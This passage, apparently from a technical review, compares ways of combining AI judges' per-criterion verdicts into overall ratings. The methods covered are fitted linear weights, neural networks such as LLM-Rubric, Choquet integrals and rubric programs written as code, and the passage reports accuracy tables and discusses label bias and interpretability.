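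Cao and colleagues then fitted weights to reference labels, which came from human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark answers. If $d_k$ records which answer has more of attribute $k$, the rule is

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The rule picks the first answer whenever the expression in brackets is positive, so its choice still depends on a weighted sum. It can't reward confidence in one pair and hesitancy in another if all the other attribute comparisons are the same.

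Using separate weights for each source raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97% on pairs kept out of the fitting, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges, the researchers also put the six attributes with the largest weights into a written rubric and asked each judge for an overall choice. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the labels.

| Judge | Unadapted | Written rubric, 6 attributes | Fitted weights, 6 attributes | Fitted weights, 87 attributes | Fine-tuned judge |
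|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

With the same six attributes, fitted weights beat the written rubric for three judges and matched it for the strongest Qwen model. But the rubric listed the attributes without setting priorities, whereas the fitted weights reflected priorities learned from thousands of labels. The comparison therefore shows the value of learning priorities from labels, but not that a weighted sum is better than an overall judgment.

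Fine-tuning retrains the judge on the labels, so it can learn interactions. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better than 87 fitted weights for three of the four judges. Cao and colleagues suggest that one set of weights per source can't capture interactions or priorities that change with the question. But with only 256 labels per source, fitted weights did better for all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points.

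*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* lets the weights vary by prompt. A small network takes the judge's scores for all the answers to a prompt, along with the type of each criterion, and returns one positive weight per criterion. With yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen3.6-27B, the learned weights put 62.0% of answer groups entirely in the right order, compared with 56.8% for equal weights. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, the share rose only from 75.8% to 76.2%. All answers to a prompt share the same weights, so the method can't represent interactions between criteria either.

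### Rules that can learn interactions

A network that turns all the scores directly into an overall rating can represent interactions. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), first presented in 2024, describes an early version of such a network. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions, each in a separate call, about conversations in which users sought technical help. The questions covered qualities such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction. A network with two small hidden layers used the probability of every possible answer to each question to predict how satisfied a particular human annotator would say the user was, from 1 to 4.

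The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 synthetic conversations, then tested it on 223 conversations that annotators had both held with an AI system and rated. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same rating for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
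| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That rating adjusted to each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric without annotator-specific settings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric given the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The extra questions helped a lot, since GPT-3.5's overall rating alone was less accurate than predicting the same number every time. But the two columns are hard to reconcile. If both describe the same pooled ratings, a correlation of 0.35 should leave the error only slightly below 0.82. Perhaps the correlation measures agreement within each annotator's ratings, while much of the reduction in error comes from learning how generous each annotator is. The last row suggests that GPT-3.5's answers to the individual questions were a major source of error. Hashemi and colleagues didn't compare the network with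 a weighted sum of the same inputs, so the results don't show whether interactions mattered.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Ten AI judges each scored 2,000 answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The researchers then fitted several rules to overall ratings and tested them on a fifth of the answers. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in overall ratings that a rule explains.

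| Rule | $R^2$ | Can represent interactions? |
|---|---:|---|
| Plain average of ten scores | 0.498 | No |
| Fitted linear baseline | 0.544 | No |
| One fitted curve per quality, then a sum | 0.575 | No |
| Neural network | 0.578 | Yes |

The third rule, a generalized additive model, can give each quality diminishing returns, but the effect of one quality never depends on another. Adding interactions raised $R^2$ by only 0.003. This result supports Dawes's argument that sums work well on ordinary answers.

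The result may not hold for human ratings, because the labels came from AI models playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each answer's label came from one randomly chosen character. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged all 14 characters' ratings instead, the additive model reached 0.695 and the neural network 0.690. The sample also wasn't chosen to include many mixed answers, where interactions have the largest effect.

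The Choquet integral, which assigns weights to groups of criteria, is more flexible than a sum but simpler than a neural network. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which uses it to classify images, notes that a program can learn these weights from examples. A physician could then inspect the largest interactions instead of choosing every weight.

### Writing the rule as code

A language model can write the combining rule as a program, as an alternative to fitting numbers. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that code can express prerequisites, alternatives and overrides. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can activate a separate set of checks that rewards other antibiotics and penalizes recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

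The tested programs made little use of this freedom across criteria. Each had one function per criterion and added the results with equal weights, so any interaction had to be coded inside a single function. The functions checked the text directly, without an AI judge. On pairs where one answer was known to be better, the best program chose correctly 91% of the time for arguments and 53% for medical answers from HealthBench. A small AI judge with a written rubric scored 76% and 52%, and GPT-5.5 without a rubric scored 90% and 64%. Guessing would score 50%, so the programs did little better than guessing on medical answers. The best programs were also chosen from nine variants per benchmark, which inflates their scores.

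These failures concern using code to check medical text more than using it to combine verdicts. A developer could leave the verdicts to an AI judge and use a short program only for the combining rule. For the bicarbonate rubric, that rule might be a single line of code that withholds credit for the working when the dose is unsafe.

### Biased labels and unfamiliar answers

A learned rule also learns the biases in its labels. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A rule fitted to such evaluations would get better at predicting those expectations. Cao and colleagues saw a related problem with RM-Bench, one of their 17 sources. Clear differences in style made its labels so predictable that fitted weights reached near-perfect agreement for several judges. Excluding RM-Bench lowered the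 average gain from fitting weights from about 5.5 points to 3.99.

Random errors in the labels do less harm than systematic ones. When Sprejer and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training labels, $R^2$ stayed above 0.50, but it fell below 0.40 when half the labels came from raters who avoided high and low scores.

Hashemi and colleagues advise against making user satisfaction the only goal, because even a user who is truly satisfied may have received false information. They also warn that a rule with high overall accuracy can make most of its errors on one group, such as essays by speakers of a particular dialect.

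A rule can learn an interaction only if the examples include answers that meet one criterion without the other. Suppose 95% of answers either give a safe dose with careful working or do neither. Then only about 37 of 741 ratings would be of mixed answers. If training then makes well-explained overdoses common, the rule has little basis for scoring them. Hashemi and colleagues warn of this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

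Adding answers from the four-version test to the examples would help, because the writer deliberately creates the mixed cases. During training, the developer would also need labels for the model's newest answers. The experiments by Hashemi, Sprejer, Cao and their colleagues measure how well a rule predicts labels for existing answers, so they don't show how a model trained on that rule would behave.

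### Explaining the score

A learned rule can be hard to explain to the person graded. With a weighted sum, a teacher can tell a student that they lost 3 points for a missing citation. If a neural network combines the scores, the number of points lost for the same omission may depend on every other score. LLM-Rubric adds a complication because it predicts a particular annotator's opinion, so the same answer can get different ratings depending on which annotator the developer chooses.

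Simpler learned rules are easier to read, but they may reveal priorities that are hard to defend. When Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the judges' own choices, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. In the additive model by Sprejer and colleagues, harmlessness was among the least influential qualities, possibly because few of the answers were harmful. A developer who therefore dropped the criterion would leave the rule unable to penalize a harmful answer.

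Code has the same trade-off. Dhole and colleagues expect programs with more branches to express a rubric better but to be harder for people to check. They didn't test how well people understood the programs in their study. One generated function had a declared maximum score of 20, but its positive parts added up to only 19.
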